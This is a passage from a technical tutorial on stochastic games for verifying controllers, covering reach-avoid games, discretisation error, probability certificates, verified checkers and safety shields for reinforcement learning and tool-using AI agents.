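where P(s, a, B′) is the total probability of moving from s into block B′, and "best" means the maximum over actions if the controller owns s and the minimum if the adversary does. If Lⱼ₋₁ is no greater than the true value of any state in each block, none of these sums exceeds the true one, so Lⱼ(B) is no greater than Vⱼ(s) for any s in B. The upper bound Uⱼ(B) replaces the minimum over s with a maximum.

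For example, merge s0 and c into one block B, and let the target be g.

| Steps left j | Lower bound Lⱼ(B) | Vⱼ(s0) | Vⱼ(c) | Upper bound Uⱼ(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.271 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.676 |

The lower bound is poor because stalling leads back to B, where the hostile abstraction player can choose c again. The adversary stalls three times in a row, and the controller never gets to move fast. The probability of success is then 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271.

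Knowing the starting state narrows the range considerably. If play starts in s0, the abstraction player has no choice before the first move. Careful is then worth between L₂(B) = 0.19 and U₂(B) = 0.64, and fast is worth 0.6 in either case, so the range for three steps is 0.6 to 0.64.

Splitting B into its two states restores the original game and the exact value of 0.64. In a larger model, the first blocks to split are those where the hostile and helpful abstraction players pick different states, because the missing detail affects the answer there. Kwiatkowska and colleagues' program repeats such splits automatically, and for their timed systems it reaches the exact probability after a finite number of refinements.

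The abstraction player's choice, the owner's action and the random outcome together count as one step. Some tools give the abstraction player states of its own, so each move takes two transitions. In such a model, a limit of 3 allows only one complete move, so the lower bound from B would be 0.1 instead of 0.271.

Merging states must also preserve the number of steps that play takes. If the designer removed c and combined the action careful and the adversary's reply into a single move, play would return to s0 after one step instead of two, and the controller would appear to have more time than it does.

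The controller picks its action after the abstraction player has chosen, so the lower bound assumes that the controller sees which original state it is in. A real controller that sees only the block may be unable to achieve that bound.

### Reach-avoid games with continuous states

A stochastic hybrid system combines a finite set of modes, such as "straight flight" and "left turn", with continuous quantities such as position and speed. In *Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Dynamical Games* (2011), Kamgarpour, Ding and colleagues stated the reach-avoid problem for such systems with an adversary. Time still advances in steps, but the next state can be any point in a continuous region.

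The recursion has the same form as before, with an integral instead of a sum. Let τ(dy | x, a, d) be the distribution of the next state y when play is in x, the controller chooses a and the adversary chooses d. The rules for the deadline and for target and unsafe states do not change. For every other state x and j ≥ 1,

Vⱼ(x) = max over a of min over d of ∫ Vⱼ₋₁(y) τ(dy | x, a, d).

In each step, the controller chooses first and the adversary sees this choice before replying, so ten steps here correspond to twenty moves in a turn-based game. As in the earlier comparison of move orders, the result is also a valid guarantee for a system in which both players act at once.

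*A Stochastic Games Framework for Verification and Control* (Ding, Kamgarpour and colleagues, 2013) proves that this recursion gives the guaranteed value and that both players have optimal deterministic strategies. The proof assumes that the action sets are compact (for ranges of numbers, this means closed and bounded) and that the probabilities of next states change continuously with the actions. The probabilities may still jump as the state changes, for example when a vehicle crosses onto ice.

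Ding and colleagues work out one case by hand. A system at position v moves in one step to 2v + a + d + η, where the controller chooses a and the adversary chooses d, both between −1 and 1, and the noise η is uniform between −1 and 1. The target is the region within 1/4 of the origin. If v is between 1/4 and 1/2, the controller's best action is a = −2v, which cancels the drift. The adversary then chooses d = 1 or d = −1, so the next position is uniform over [0, 2] or [−2, 0] and lands in the target with probability 1/8.

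The order of moves matters here too. From v = 0.4, the controller guarantees a probability of 0.125 of hitting the target if it moves first. If the adversary moved first, it would choose d = 1 and the controller would reply with a = −1. The next position would then be uniform between −0.2 and 1.8, and the probability would rise to 0.225.

### A quadrotor and two aircraft

In Kamgarpour and colleagues' example, a quadrotor helicopter has one second, divided into ten steps, to reach a hover region over a moving ground vehicle. Along one horizontal axis, it must come within 0.2 metres of the vehicle's position and 0.2 metres per second of its speed. On the way, it must stay within 1.2 metres of that position and 1 metre per second of that speed. The quadrotor chooses a tilt of up to 10 degrees, and the vehicle may accelerate at up to 0.4 metres per second squared in either direction.

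The researchers computed the values on a grid of 61 × 41 combinations of position and speed and mapped the starting conditions with contour lines of equal probability. From a start inside the 0.8 contour, the computed strategy reaches the hover region with probability at least 0.8 however the vehicle accelerates. The calculation treats the two horizontal axes separately, so it doesn't bound the probability of meeting the conditions for both axes at the same step. The quadrotor could line up along one axis at one step and along the other later.

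Ding and colleagues applied the method to air traffic. Two aircraft fly at 6 nautical miles per minute, and each can fly straight or turn left or right at one degree per second. The controlled aircraft tries to stay at least 5 nautical miles from the other, whose pilot may choose any of these maneuvers, while wind disturbs both aircraft's positions. The 2.5-minute horizon has ten 15-second steps.

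The state has three dimensions, two for relative position and one for relative heading, and the grid has 121 × 81 × 73 points, about 715,000. The computed map marks the starting positions from which the worst-case risk of a conflict is at least 1 per cent. Under the optimal strategy, the aircraft flies straight when the other aircraft is far away and turns as the other approaches the marked region. An onboard computer can store the strategy as a lookup table.

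The model checks the separation only once per 15-second step. The relative position can change by up to 3 nautical miles in that time, so the aircraft could come too close and separate again between checks. For straight flight, using a radius of 5.23 instead of 5 nautical miles in the model would rule this out.

### Discretisation error

In both examples, the program divides a continuous region into a grid of cells, treats every point in a cell like its centre, and runs backward induction on the resulting finite game. Kamgarpour and colleagues cite a proof that, for safety problems with one decision-maker, the grid's error shrinks in proportion to the cell size. Ding and colleagues left convergence for games to future work.

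The bound kδ from the interval games also applies to grids when the players have finitely many actions. Suppose the target and the unsafe region each consist of whole cells, and that moving from any point to the centre of its cell changes the probability of any set of next states by at most δ, whatever the players do. Then the grid's k-step values are within kδ of the true ones. By the same induction, a controller that always plays the action computed for the current cell guarantees at least the grid value minus kδ.

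The required cell width depends on the noise. Suppose the next position is the current position plus the players' actions plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Shifting a Gaussian by a distance m changes the probability of any set by at most 0.4m/σ. In one dimension, a point in a cell of width h is at most h/2 from the centre, so δ is at most 0.2h/σ. To keep the error within 0.01 over ten steps, δ must be at most 0.001, which means cells of width 0.005σ.

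| Dimensions | Cells needed for a region 10σ wide in each direction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 8 million |
| 3 | about 42 billion |

Doubling the step limit while tolerating the same error halves the permitted cell width. In three dimensions, this multiplies the number of cells by eight, and the program must also run twice as many rounds. Ding and colleagues put the practical limit of grid methods at about four continuous dimensions.

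The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that the errors of all steps add up in the same direction. The points of the aircraft grid are a quarter of a nautical mile apart, so the bound would guarantee an error of at most 0.01 only if the wind noise had a standard deviation of at least 50 nautical miles per step. The bound therefore does not guarantee the accuracy of the 1 per cent contour, although the contour is probably a good approximation.

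Replacing the controller's continuous actions with a finite list can only lower its guaranteed value, so the result is still a valid guarantee, but doing the same to the adversary's actions can make the result too high. In the quadrotor calculation, the vehicle's acceleration takes only the values −0.4, −0.3 and so on up to 0.4. A rigorous bound would have to include the effect of the accelerations in between, for example by adding it to δ.

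### Guaranteed bounds for continuous systems

In *Quantitative Automata-based Controller Synthesis for Non-Autonomous Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, Tkachev, Mereacre and colleagues (2013) reduce a continuous system without an adversary to an MDP and give explicit bounds on the resulting error. Under continuity assumptions, the designer can make this error as small as desired by using more computation.

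Zhong, Lavaei and colleagues (2021) found in *Automata-Based Controller Synthesis for Stochastic Systems* that guarantees from grids can be very conservative for games. Their method runs a finite game alongside the real system and matches the two step by step. The outputs, such as the positions of the real and simulated vehicles, stay within a distance ε of each other unless the match fails, which happens with probability at most δ per step. To allow for this distance, the finite game uses a safe region reduced by ε. Over k steps the match fails with probability at most kδ, so the error bound again grows with the horizon, but ε need not be small enough to make the transition probabilities nearly equal.

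Zhong and colleagues tested the method on a quadrotor and obtained a less conservative guarantee than earlier grid methods gave. Their method also handles requirements more complex than reach-avoid, such as staying within limits that depend on where the system starts. An automaton tracks which part of the requirement applies, and its state becomes part of the game's state.

Interval games also give guaranteed bounds. For each cell and each pair of actions, the designer computes the smallest and largest probabilities, over all points in the cell, of moving into every other cell. Suppose the next position is x + η, with η uniform between −1 and 1. From a point x between 0 and 0.2, the probability of landing between 1 and 1.2 is x/2, so the interval for this pair of cells runs from 0 to 0.1. Backward induction then gives a lower bound on the true value with a hostile nature and an upper bound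 with a helpful one. These bounds need no separate error term, and smaller cells bring them closer together.

The assumption that nature chooses new probabilities at each step suits this use because the game can be at a different point of the cell on every visit. The bounds are still somewhat conservative, since nature may combine probabilities that no single point of the cell would produce.

He and Parker's 2026 implementation gives an idea of the possible scale, although they did not test it on continuous systems. Their largest model has about three times as many states as the aircraft grid has points, but it averages only about four transitions per state. Gaussian noise can move the game from any cell to any other, so the number of transitions would limit the grid's size before the number of states did. The method also requires a positive lower bound on the probability of every possible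 transition. Gaussian noise meets this condition, but the uniform noise in the last example does not. Queries with a deadline do not need the condition in principle, because each round only has to find the worst distribution once.

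## Certifying a controller against every adversary strategy

The guaranteed value is that of the best controller a game allows. The controller a designer deploys may do worse, so the designer also has to compute its worst case and give others a way to check the result.

### The procedure

Certifying a controller takes six steps:

1. State the claim, including the event, the start states, the step limit and the threshold.
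2. Fix the controller together with everything it remembers, such as its clock.
3. Compute the smallest and largest probability of the event over all adversary strategies.
4. Compare the smallest probability with the guaranteed value of the game.
5. Repeat the computation under changed assumptions.
6. Have someone else check the result with a different program.

An example claim is that play from s0 reaches g within 3 steps with probability at least 0.6, whatever the adversary does. If the claim covered several start states, the controller would have to meet the threshold from each of them.

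Fixing the controller leaves an MDP whose states include the controller's clock, so s0 with three steps left and s0 with one step left are separate states with one action each. Backward induction on this MDP, first with a minimising adversary and then with a maximising one, gives the controller's interval.

| Controller | Minimum | Maximum | Claim of at least 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| always careful | 0.10 | 0.70 | fails |
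| always fast | 0.60 | 0.60 | passes |
| careful first, then fast | 0.64 | 0.70 | passes |

"Always careful" fails even though its maximum equals that of the best controller, because a high maximum shows only that the controller is likely to succeed against at least one adversary. Both controllers reach g in 70 per cent of runs against an adversary who always strikes, so testing them against that adversary would not reveal the difference.

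The designer can compare the minimum with the guaranteed value of 0.64 to see what needs repair. "Always careful" falls 0.54 short of that value, so the designer can meet the claim by changing the controller. If the claim were "at least 0.65", every controller would fail, and the designer would have to change the system, the deadline or the claim.

For the fifth step, the designer changes one assumption at a time and recomputes the minimum for each controller that passed.

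| Changed assumption | Always fast | Careful first, then fast |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| fast reaches g with probability 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.622 |
| strike reaches g with probability 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| stall always returns play to s0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| the deadline is 2 steps, but the clock still starts at 3 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| the adversary can also stay in c | 0.60 | 0 |

"Always fast" has no margin, but it depends on a single probability. The step-dependent controller still passes if that probability drops to 0.556, because 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.556 is just over 0.6. But it also relies on an accurate clock and a complete list of the adversary's actions. A designer who has measured the fast action thoroughly but knows little about the adversary may reasonably deploy "always fast", even though its guarantee is lower.

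### Inequalities that prove the bound

A certificate lets someone check the minimum without trusting the program that computed it. Let σⱼ(s) be the action that the controller takes in state s with j steps left. A certificate for a lower bound consists of vectors x₀, x₁, …, xₖ, each of which gives every state a number between 0 and 1. The numbers have to meet these conditions:

- x₀(s) = 0 if s is not a target state;
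- xⱼ(s) = 0 for every j if s is unsafe and not a target state;
- for j ≥ 1 and every other non-target state s that the controller owns, xⱼ(s) ≤ Σ P(s, σⱼ(s), s′) · xⱼ₋₁(s′);
- for j ≥ 1 and every other non-target state s that the adversary owns, xⱼ(s) ≤ Σ P(s, a, s′) · xⱼ₋₁(s′) for every available action a.

If they hold, the controller succeeds from s within k steps with probability at least xₖ(s) against every adversary strategy.

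To prove this, we give each play a score. After i moves, the score is xₖ₋ᵢ of the current state, and it stops changing once play enters a target or unsafe state. The third condition ensures that the expected score does not fall when the controller moves. The fourth ensures the same for each adversary action, and therefore for any random mixture of actions, however the adversary's choice depends on the history. The expected final score is therefore at least the starting score, xₖ(s). The final score is at most 1 if play succeeded and 0 if it did not, so the probability of success is at least the expected final score, and hence at least xₖ(s).

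These vectors prove the bound of 0.64 for the step-dependent controller:

| Vector | s0 | c | g | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₃ | 0.64 | 0.64 | 1 | 0 |
| x₂ | 0.6 | 0.64 | 1 | 0 |
| x₁ | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| x₀ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

For play that starts in s0, only four of the inequalities matter:

- careful with three steps left: 0.64 ≤ x₂(c) = 0.64;
- strike with two steps left: 0.64 ≤ 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7;
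- stall with two steps left: 0.64 ≤ 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.64;
- fast with one step left: 0.6 ≤ 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

A false claim fails at an identifiable inequality. A certificate claiming 0.7 would need x₂(c) to be 0.7. The stall inequality would then require x₁(s0) to be at least 2/3, but fast allows only 0.6. A checker that omitted stall would accept 0.7, so the checker must read the adversary's actions from the model, not from the certificate.

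The certificate's entries need not be the exact values. For the original claim of 0.6, x₃(s0) = 0.6, x₂(c) = 0.6 and x₁(s0) = 0.56 are enough. These entries leave a margin in some of the inequalities, so the certificate remains valid if the probability of reaching g drops to 0.56 for fast or to 0.6 for strike.

An upper bound on risk uses the reverse inequalities. The vectors y₀, …, yₖ must be at least 1 in unsafe states and at least 0 elsewhere. In safe states, yⱼ(s) must also be at least Σ P(s, a, s′) · yⱼ₋₁(s′), for the chosen action if the controller moves and for every action if the adversary moves. The risk from s within k steps is then at most yₖ(s). For the step-dependent controller, the values y₁(s0) = 0.4, y₂(c) = 0.36 and y₃(s0) = 0.36 prove that the worst-case risk is at most 0.36.

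A certificate can also show that no controller does better. The designer fixes an adversary strategy and checks an upper bound on success for every controller action. In the example, the vectors in the table also provide this bound. If the adversary always stalls, each entry is at least as large as the sum for every controller action, so 0.64 is also an upper bound.

### Shorter certificates

Checking the inequalities takes about as many multiplications as backward induction, so a step-limited certificate saves little time. But the checker can be a very short program, use exact fractions, and test the inequalities in any order. Storage is a bigger problem because the certificate has one vector for each number of steps left.

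If a single vector y satisfies the risk inequalities when used on both sides, it bounds the risk for every step limit. For "always careful", the values 0.3 in s0 and c, 0 in g and 1 in u work, because strike gives exactly 0.3 and stall gives 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. The risk is therefore at most 0.3 however long play lasts.

If no single vector gives a useful bound, a designer can let the vector's expected value rise by a small amount c per step. Setting yⱼ(s) = y(s) + jc satisfies the step-indexed inequalities, so the risk within k steps is at most y(s) + kc. For a machine that fails with probability 0.001 at each step, y = 0 in the working state and c = 0.001 give a bound of 0.1 for 100 steps, while the true risk is about 0.095. *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (2025) traces this c-martingale method to Kushner in 1967 and credits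 Steinhardt and Tedrake with applying it to finite-horizon safety certificates in 2012.

In a continuous system, each vector becomes a function of the state. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2026) uses time-varying and time-invariant certificates for both finite and infinite horizons. It finds the functions with sum-of-squares optimisation, which proves that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. The method can verify a given controller or search for a controller and a certificate together.

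### Verified checkers for MDPs and certificates for games

Fixing the controller leaves an MDP, so a designer can use existing MDP certificates. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) covers queries without a step limit. Certifying an upper bound on risk requires only a single vector. Certifying a lower bound on the probability of reaching a target requires more, because values that are too high also satisfy the inequalities inside an end component, where play can circulate forever.

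Chatterjee and colleagues rule out such values with a ranking function, which gives each state a whole number or infinity. In a non-target state with a finite number, every adversary action must have some chance of leading to a state with a smaller number, and only states with finite numbers may be assigned a positive probability of success. Step-indexed vectors need no ranking function because the number of steps left falls with every move and x₀ is 0 outside the target.

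The researchers proved their conditions correct in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL and generated a verified checker from the proof. They also extended the model checker Storm to produce certificates, and obtained valid ones for 396 of 447 benchmark problems. Ordinary floating-point rounding often produced invalid certificates, because an error in the last digit can break an inequality. Directed rounding and smaller updates at each iteration made many more certificates valid.

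Producing a certificate usually took up to twice as long as an ordinary run when both used exact arithmetic, and 1.5 to 4 times as long when both used floating-point interval iteration. The verified checker took a few seconds for models with up to about 100,000 states and usually under 30 seconds for models with up to a million. The checker can handle a step-limited query if the state includes the number of steps left, but the five-sensor model from the earlier timing comparison would then have about 100 million states for k = 1,000. A checker that reads two consecutive vectors at a time would suit step-limited queries better.

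*Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) compares fixed-point certificates with Farkas certificates, an older kind that comes from linear programming. Farkas certificates originally proved a bound only for the initial state and one fixed threshold, whereas a fixed-point certificate bounds the probability in every state. The difference matters if the claim covers several start states.

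Kohlen and colleagues verified the solver itself, so its results need no separate certificate. They added their code to the tool mcsta, which already had verified algorithms for finding strongly connected components and end components. Their verification covers only that solver, whereas a verified checker can accept results from any program, including a fast one with bugs.

*Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games* (Baier, Cauquil and colleagues, 2026) extends the single-vector risk inequalities to games by requiring them to hold for every action of the opponent. It also uses a certificate to describe a set of safe controllers. In one example, a robot can take a safe path to a factory or a risky path on which it gets stuck with probability 0.5. If the permitted risk is 0.25, a certificate can allow the robot to take the risky path with any probability up to 0.5.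 A certificate with a value of 0 at the start would also be valid, but would allow only the safe path.

This flexibility is useful when conditions change during operation. Baier and colleagues simulated a robot sharing a grid with a human, where each action caused a random amount of wear. The original strategy guaranteed success with probability about 0.86. At each location, the adaptive robot chose the permitted mixture of actions that caused the least wear. Over 2,000 runs of 1,000 steps, total wear fell by 40 per cent without lowering the required probability. The simulated human moved at random, so these runs did not test the worst case.

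Their prototype took from about one second to about a minute on models with 257 to 34,645 states. It handles objectives without a deadline and has no formally verified checker. Chatterjee and colleagues have such a checker and name extending it to stochastic games as future work.

### Recovery of a sensor network

Chen and colleagues asked how quickly a network of sensors can recover from a bad decision if some sensors are faulty or hostile. The sensors have to agree on the best of three targets, with qualities 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Each sensor stores a preferred target and a confidence level of 1 or 2. When active, it can sleep, explore a random target, or compare its preference with another sensor's.

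The rules make a bad agreement hard to undo. A sensor that prefers the worst target has a one-in-three chance of exploring the best one, and then switches with probability 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, so one exploration succeeds with probability about 0.27. When two sensors compare different preferences, each sensor's chance of winning is proportional to its target's quality times the square of its confidence. This product is 1 both for a sensor that prefers the best target with confidence 1 and for one that prefers the worst target with confidence 2, so the worst target wins half the time.

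The researchers started with all sensors preferring the worst target and computed the probability that a coalition C could reach a good state within n steps, whatever the other sensors did. They modelled three, four and five sensors and tried two definitions of a good state. The first required C to be able to bring all sensors to the best target within another 10 steps with probability above 0.9:

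⟨⟨C⟩⟩Pmax=?[F≤n ⟨⟨C⟩⟩P>0.9[F≤10 all sensors prefer the best target]].

Under this definition, larger coalitions recovered faster. The second definition required that C could bring about agreement on the best target with an expected energy use below 0.5 millijoules. A coalition of one sensor then did better than any larger coalition, and coalitions of two did better than larger ones early in the recovery. This is probably because only the coalition's own energy counts toward the limit. A communication uses 1 millijoule and an exploration 0.1, so the limit allows the whole coalition an average of five explorations or half a communication.

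These probabilities are upper limits on what real sensors could achieve, because the model lets the coalition know which sensors are faulty. To certify an actual recovery program, a designer would fix the program for every sensor and then let the adversary choose which sensors to take over before play begins. With two hostile sensors out of five, the designer would take the minimum probability over the ten possible pairs. This minimum is valid without assuming that the healthy sensors can identify the hostile ones, because the fixed program has no access to the adversary's choice.

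### Shields that block risky actions

A shield is a program that monitors a controller and blocks actions whose risk is too high. Engineers use shields in reinforcement learning, where a controller learns by trial and error and may try dangerous actions. If the controller acts as safely as possible after taking action a in state s with h steps left, the risk of a is Σ P(s, a, s′) · Rₕ₋₁(s′), where Rⱼ is the worst-case risk over j steps from the earlier safety recursion.

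*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes TempestPy, a software library that computes these risks for MDPs and turn-based games. A typical shield blocks any action whose risk of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps is above 0.05. If every action exceeds the threshold, the shield allows the least risky one. It can remove unsafe actions before the controller chooses, or replace an unsafe choice afterwards.

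In one experiment, a learning agent had to cross a grid without being caught by an adversary. With a shield that allowed no risk, the agent quickly learned to reach its goal and kept avoiding the adversary. Without a shield, the adversary still caught it regularly late in training. These results are averages over five training runs, and the query had no step limit.

A low risk for each action does not guarantee a low total risk. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent makes two choices in a row, each between a harmless action and one that causes an accident with probability 0.1. The agent then makes an unavoidable move that also causes an accident with probability 0.1. A shield with a threshold of 0.2 would allow each risky action, because each has a calculated risk of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. But an agent that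 takes both has a total risk of 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271.

The problem does not arise if the permitted risk is 0, as in the grid experiment. For any permitted risk strictly between 0 and 1, Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can both guarantee that limit and leave every safe controller unchanged. Suppose play moves to one of two rooms with equal probability, and each room has a harmless action and one that always causes an accident. With a permitted risk of 0.5, a controller may choose the harmful action in one room but not in both. A shield that observes a harmful choice in one room cannot determine what the controller would have chosen in the other.

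A designer can resolve this by deciding in advance where to allow the risk. Heck and colleagues build such shields from logs of the agent's behaviour, adding a logged choice only if the total worst-case risk stays below the limit. The next table shows results in a power-management model for an agent that ignores safety, with a permitted risk of 0.01.

| Shield | Total risk | Share of actions allowed |
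|---|---|---|
| fixed allowance of extra risk per action | 0.479 | 100% |
| only the safest actions | 0 | 77.1% |
| built from logs | 0.010 | 79.2% |

The agent's risk here was 0.479 with or without the per-action shield. The gain from using logs was small in this model but larger in a corridor model with a permitted risk of 0.1, where the share of allowed actions rose from 2 to about 20 per cent. The new shields handled at least 700 decisions per second. They work for MDPs, which have no adversary.

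A designer can use the risk certificate defined above to build a safe shield for a game with a step limit. The shield allows an action only if it satisfies the inequality for the current state and number of steps left, so the total risk cannot exceed yₖ(s). In the example with two risky choices, the designer can set the allowance before the second choice to 0.1, which permits only the first risky action, or to 0.19, which permits only the second.

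A shield can also greatly weaken a reachability guarantee. In the running example, fast has a risk of 0.4, so a shield with a threshold of 0.35 blocks it. The controller then has to play careful every time, which lowers its guaranteed probability of reaching g within three steps from 0.64 to 0.1. The designer should therefore certify the controller and its shield as one system.

### Learned controllers

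In 2023, Parker named verifying controllers trained by reinforcement learning as a natural direction for game-based tools. If the controller is a neural network and the game has few enough states to enumerate, the network's size does not matter. The designer runs the network once for every state and number of steps left, records its action, and certifies the resulting table like any other controller.

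If the network is too complicated to analyse everywhere, the designer can let the adversary make the unknown choices. Suppose a learned controller's first move in s0 is unknown, but a shield forces it to play fast with one step left. The probability of success is 0.6 if the first move is fast, and is guaranteed to be at least 0.64 if it is careful. Every such controller therefore reaches g within three steps with probability at least 0.6. If the first move is careful but the last is unknown, the guarantee is only 0.1, so it is more important to verify the last decision.

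*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) applies this idea to AI agents that call other programs. It bounds the probability of entering an unsafe state within T steps for every controller that uses only permitted actions. The recursion takes the maximum over those actions, so the bound remains valid if the company replaces the underlying AI model. Because the transition probabilities are usually unknown, the method uses logs to compute an upper bound on the risk. In the running example, the maximum three-step risk is 0.4, or 0.3 if the rules forbid the action *fast*.

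Other methods train a network to be easier to certify. *ProSh* (2025) adds a shield to reinforcement learning without a model of the environment. Its guarantee depends on how accurately a second learned function estimates the risk of a backup controller, and its theory covers only deterministic environments. The guarantee is therefore weaker evidence than a bound from a known model.

*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trains a neural controller together with a certificate, so that a failed check directly guides further training. The certificate is a function with a value of at least β throughout the unsafe region, and it guarantees that the system reaches the goal before an accident with probability at least 1 − 1/β, which is 0.95 for β = 20. The method works in continuous time and does not bound the time to reach the goal, so it cannot support a claim with a deadline. The time-varying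 certificates of Mazouz and colleagues handle deadlines but use polynomial functions.

Both methods treat disturbances as random noise. To cover an adversary in discrete time, the certificate's inequality would have to hold for every adversary action at every point of the state space, which is a harder optimisation problem. For discrete-time systems, *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* derives upper bounds on the probability of staying safe. These bounds can show that a learned controller is too dangerous, but they cannot certify that it is safe.

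### Gaps between the model and the deployed system

A valid certificate proves a statement only about the model. The most serious gap between the model and the real system is usually a missing adversary action, because it can reduce a guarantee to zero. For example, if the adversary can stay in c, the step-dependent controller's guarantee drops from 0.64 to 0. Adding this action to the model adds one inequality for each number of steps left, and the old certificate then fails the check.

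Transition probabilities can be wrong because the data are poor or equipment wears out. Using intervals instead of exact probabilities protects against errors of a known size. With the intervals used earlier for fast and strike, both controllers that passed the claim of 0.6 would fail it.

The deployed controller can also differ from the certified one. For example, if the controller restarts during play and its clock resets to three, the guarantee drops to 0.1. TempestPy needs a function that converts sensor observations into model states, and a mistake in that function makes the shield look up the wrong state. The checker of Chatterjee and colleagues is verified, but the code that builds the MDP from the engineer's description is not, so an error in that code can produce a correct certificate for the wrong system.

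Monitoring can reveal many of these gaps if the system logs each state, action and clock reading. The simplest test looks for transitions that are impossible in the model. A single log entry in which play stays in c would refute the model. A second test replays the log and compares each action with the certified controller's table, which exposes a wrong clock or an outdated program.

Wrong probabilities take longer to detect. If fast reaches g with probability 0.6, the chance of 48 or fewer successes in 100 uses is about 1 per cent. A result that low is a good reason to measure the probability again. If engineers repeat the test after every few uses, they need a stricter threshold, because repeated testing makes a false alarm more likely.

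The overall success rate is also a useful check, because the guarantee holds against any adversary. Suppose the step-dependent controller succeeds in only 110 of 200 missions that start in s0. If its guarantee of 0.64 were correct, the probability of 110 or fewer successes would be at most about 0.5 per cent, even if the adversary learned from earlier missions. The designer should therefore suspect the model or the deployed software before attributing the result to a clever adversary.

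Confirming very small risks from success rates is impractical, because engineers would need about three million missions without an accident to support a risk of at most one in a million with 95 per cent confidence. They can learn more from the individual transitions that lead towards an accident, because these occur more often.

Monitoring cannot rule out an action that the adversary has not yet used. The adversary may save it for an important mission, and the logs will match the model until then. The list of the adversary's actions, like a limit on its resources, therefore has to be based on what the system physically permits, such as which messages a receiver accepts or how fast a vehicle can accelerate.
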